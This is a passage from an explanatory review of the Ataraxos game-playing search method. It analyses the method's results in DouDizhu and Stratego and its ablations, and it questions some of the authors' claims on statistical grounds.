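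Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues compared Ataraxos with two earlier programs, DouZero and its successor PerfectDou. The table shows how many points per deal Ataraxos's peasants won from each landlord, with and without search. The last column gives the difference and its standard error, calculated as if the two averages were independent.

| Landlord | Peasants without search | Peasants with search | Gain from search |
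|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos with search | 0.612 ± 0.035 | 0.696 ± 0.035 | 0.084 ± 0.049 |
| Ataraxos without search | 0.707 ± 0.011 | 0.827 ± 0.035 | 0.120 ± 0.037 |
| PerfectDou | 0.811 ± 0.011 | 0.855 ± 0.034 | 0.044 ± 0.036 |
| DouZero | 0.877 ± 0.011 | 1.003 ± 0.034 | 0.126 ± 0.036 |

The peasants did better with search against every landlord. Two of the four gains are more than three standard errors above zero, but the other two could be due to chance. The search used only 200 rollouts for each choice, compared with 10,000 in Hanabi.

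When only the landlord searched, the peasants' winnings fell from 0.707 to 0.612, a gain of 0.095 points for the landlord. When only the peasants searched, they gained 0.120 points. The difference of 0.025 is about half its standard error, so it doesn't support the claim by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues that search helped the peasants particularly. They also suggest that search improves the peasants' coordination. Testing that would require results for only one peasant searching, which they didn't publish. The published results do show that two teammates can search at the same time in a competitive game and benefit from it.

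Most of Ataraxos's advantage as a peasant comes from training rather than search. Against PerfectDou's landlord, PerfectDou's peasants win 0.601 points a deal, while Ataraxos's peasants win 0.811 without search and 0.855 with it. Averaged over both roles, Ataraxos beats PerfectDou by 0.199 ± 0.015 points a deal, and its policy network alone beats PerfectDou by 0.152 ± 0.004.

### What a single update can do

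Stratego has far more private information than any of these games. Ataraxos needs at most about 1,000 sampled arrangements and 1.26 seconds on one graphics processor to choose a move. It beat the most successful human player by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. Stratego has no teammates, so the result isn't evidence about coordination, but it shows that the method can run with this much hidden information.

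Stratego also provides the most detailed test of which parts of the search matter. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the program's Elo rating:

| Version | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| Stronger pull towards the trained policy | 2,160 | 2,124–2,201 |
| No pull towards the trained policy | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |
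| Belief that assumes random play | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
| One-fifth of the rollouts | 2,189 | 2,164–2,216 |
| No search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |

When the pull towards the trained policy is too strong, search improves the program's play less, and with no pull at all, the program plays worse than it does without search. The step-size curve in seven-card Hanabi, a very different game, shows the same pattern.

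Removing the pull towards the trained policy also makes the search far more aggressive, and both changes contribute to the drop to 1,733. The update divides each action's estimated value by the sum of two weights, 0.02 for the pull towards the trained policy and 0.002 for the pull towards a fixed reference policy. Removing the first weight reduces the divisor from 0.022 to 0.002, so differences between actions count eleven times as much. The researchers didn't adjust the other settings to compensate.

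A poor belief did much less harm. When the program assumed that its opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random, it lost about 70 points but still played better than without search. This is encouraging for games with a lot of hidden information, where every belief is an approximation.

More computation helped only modestly, as expected for a search that imitates a single update. Using five times as many rollouts added 29 points, and the two intervals overlap.
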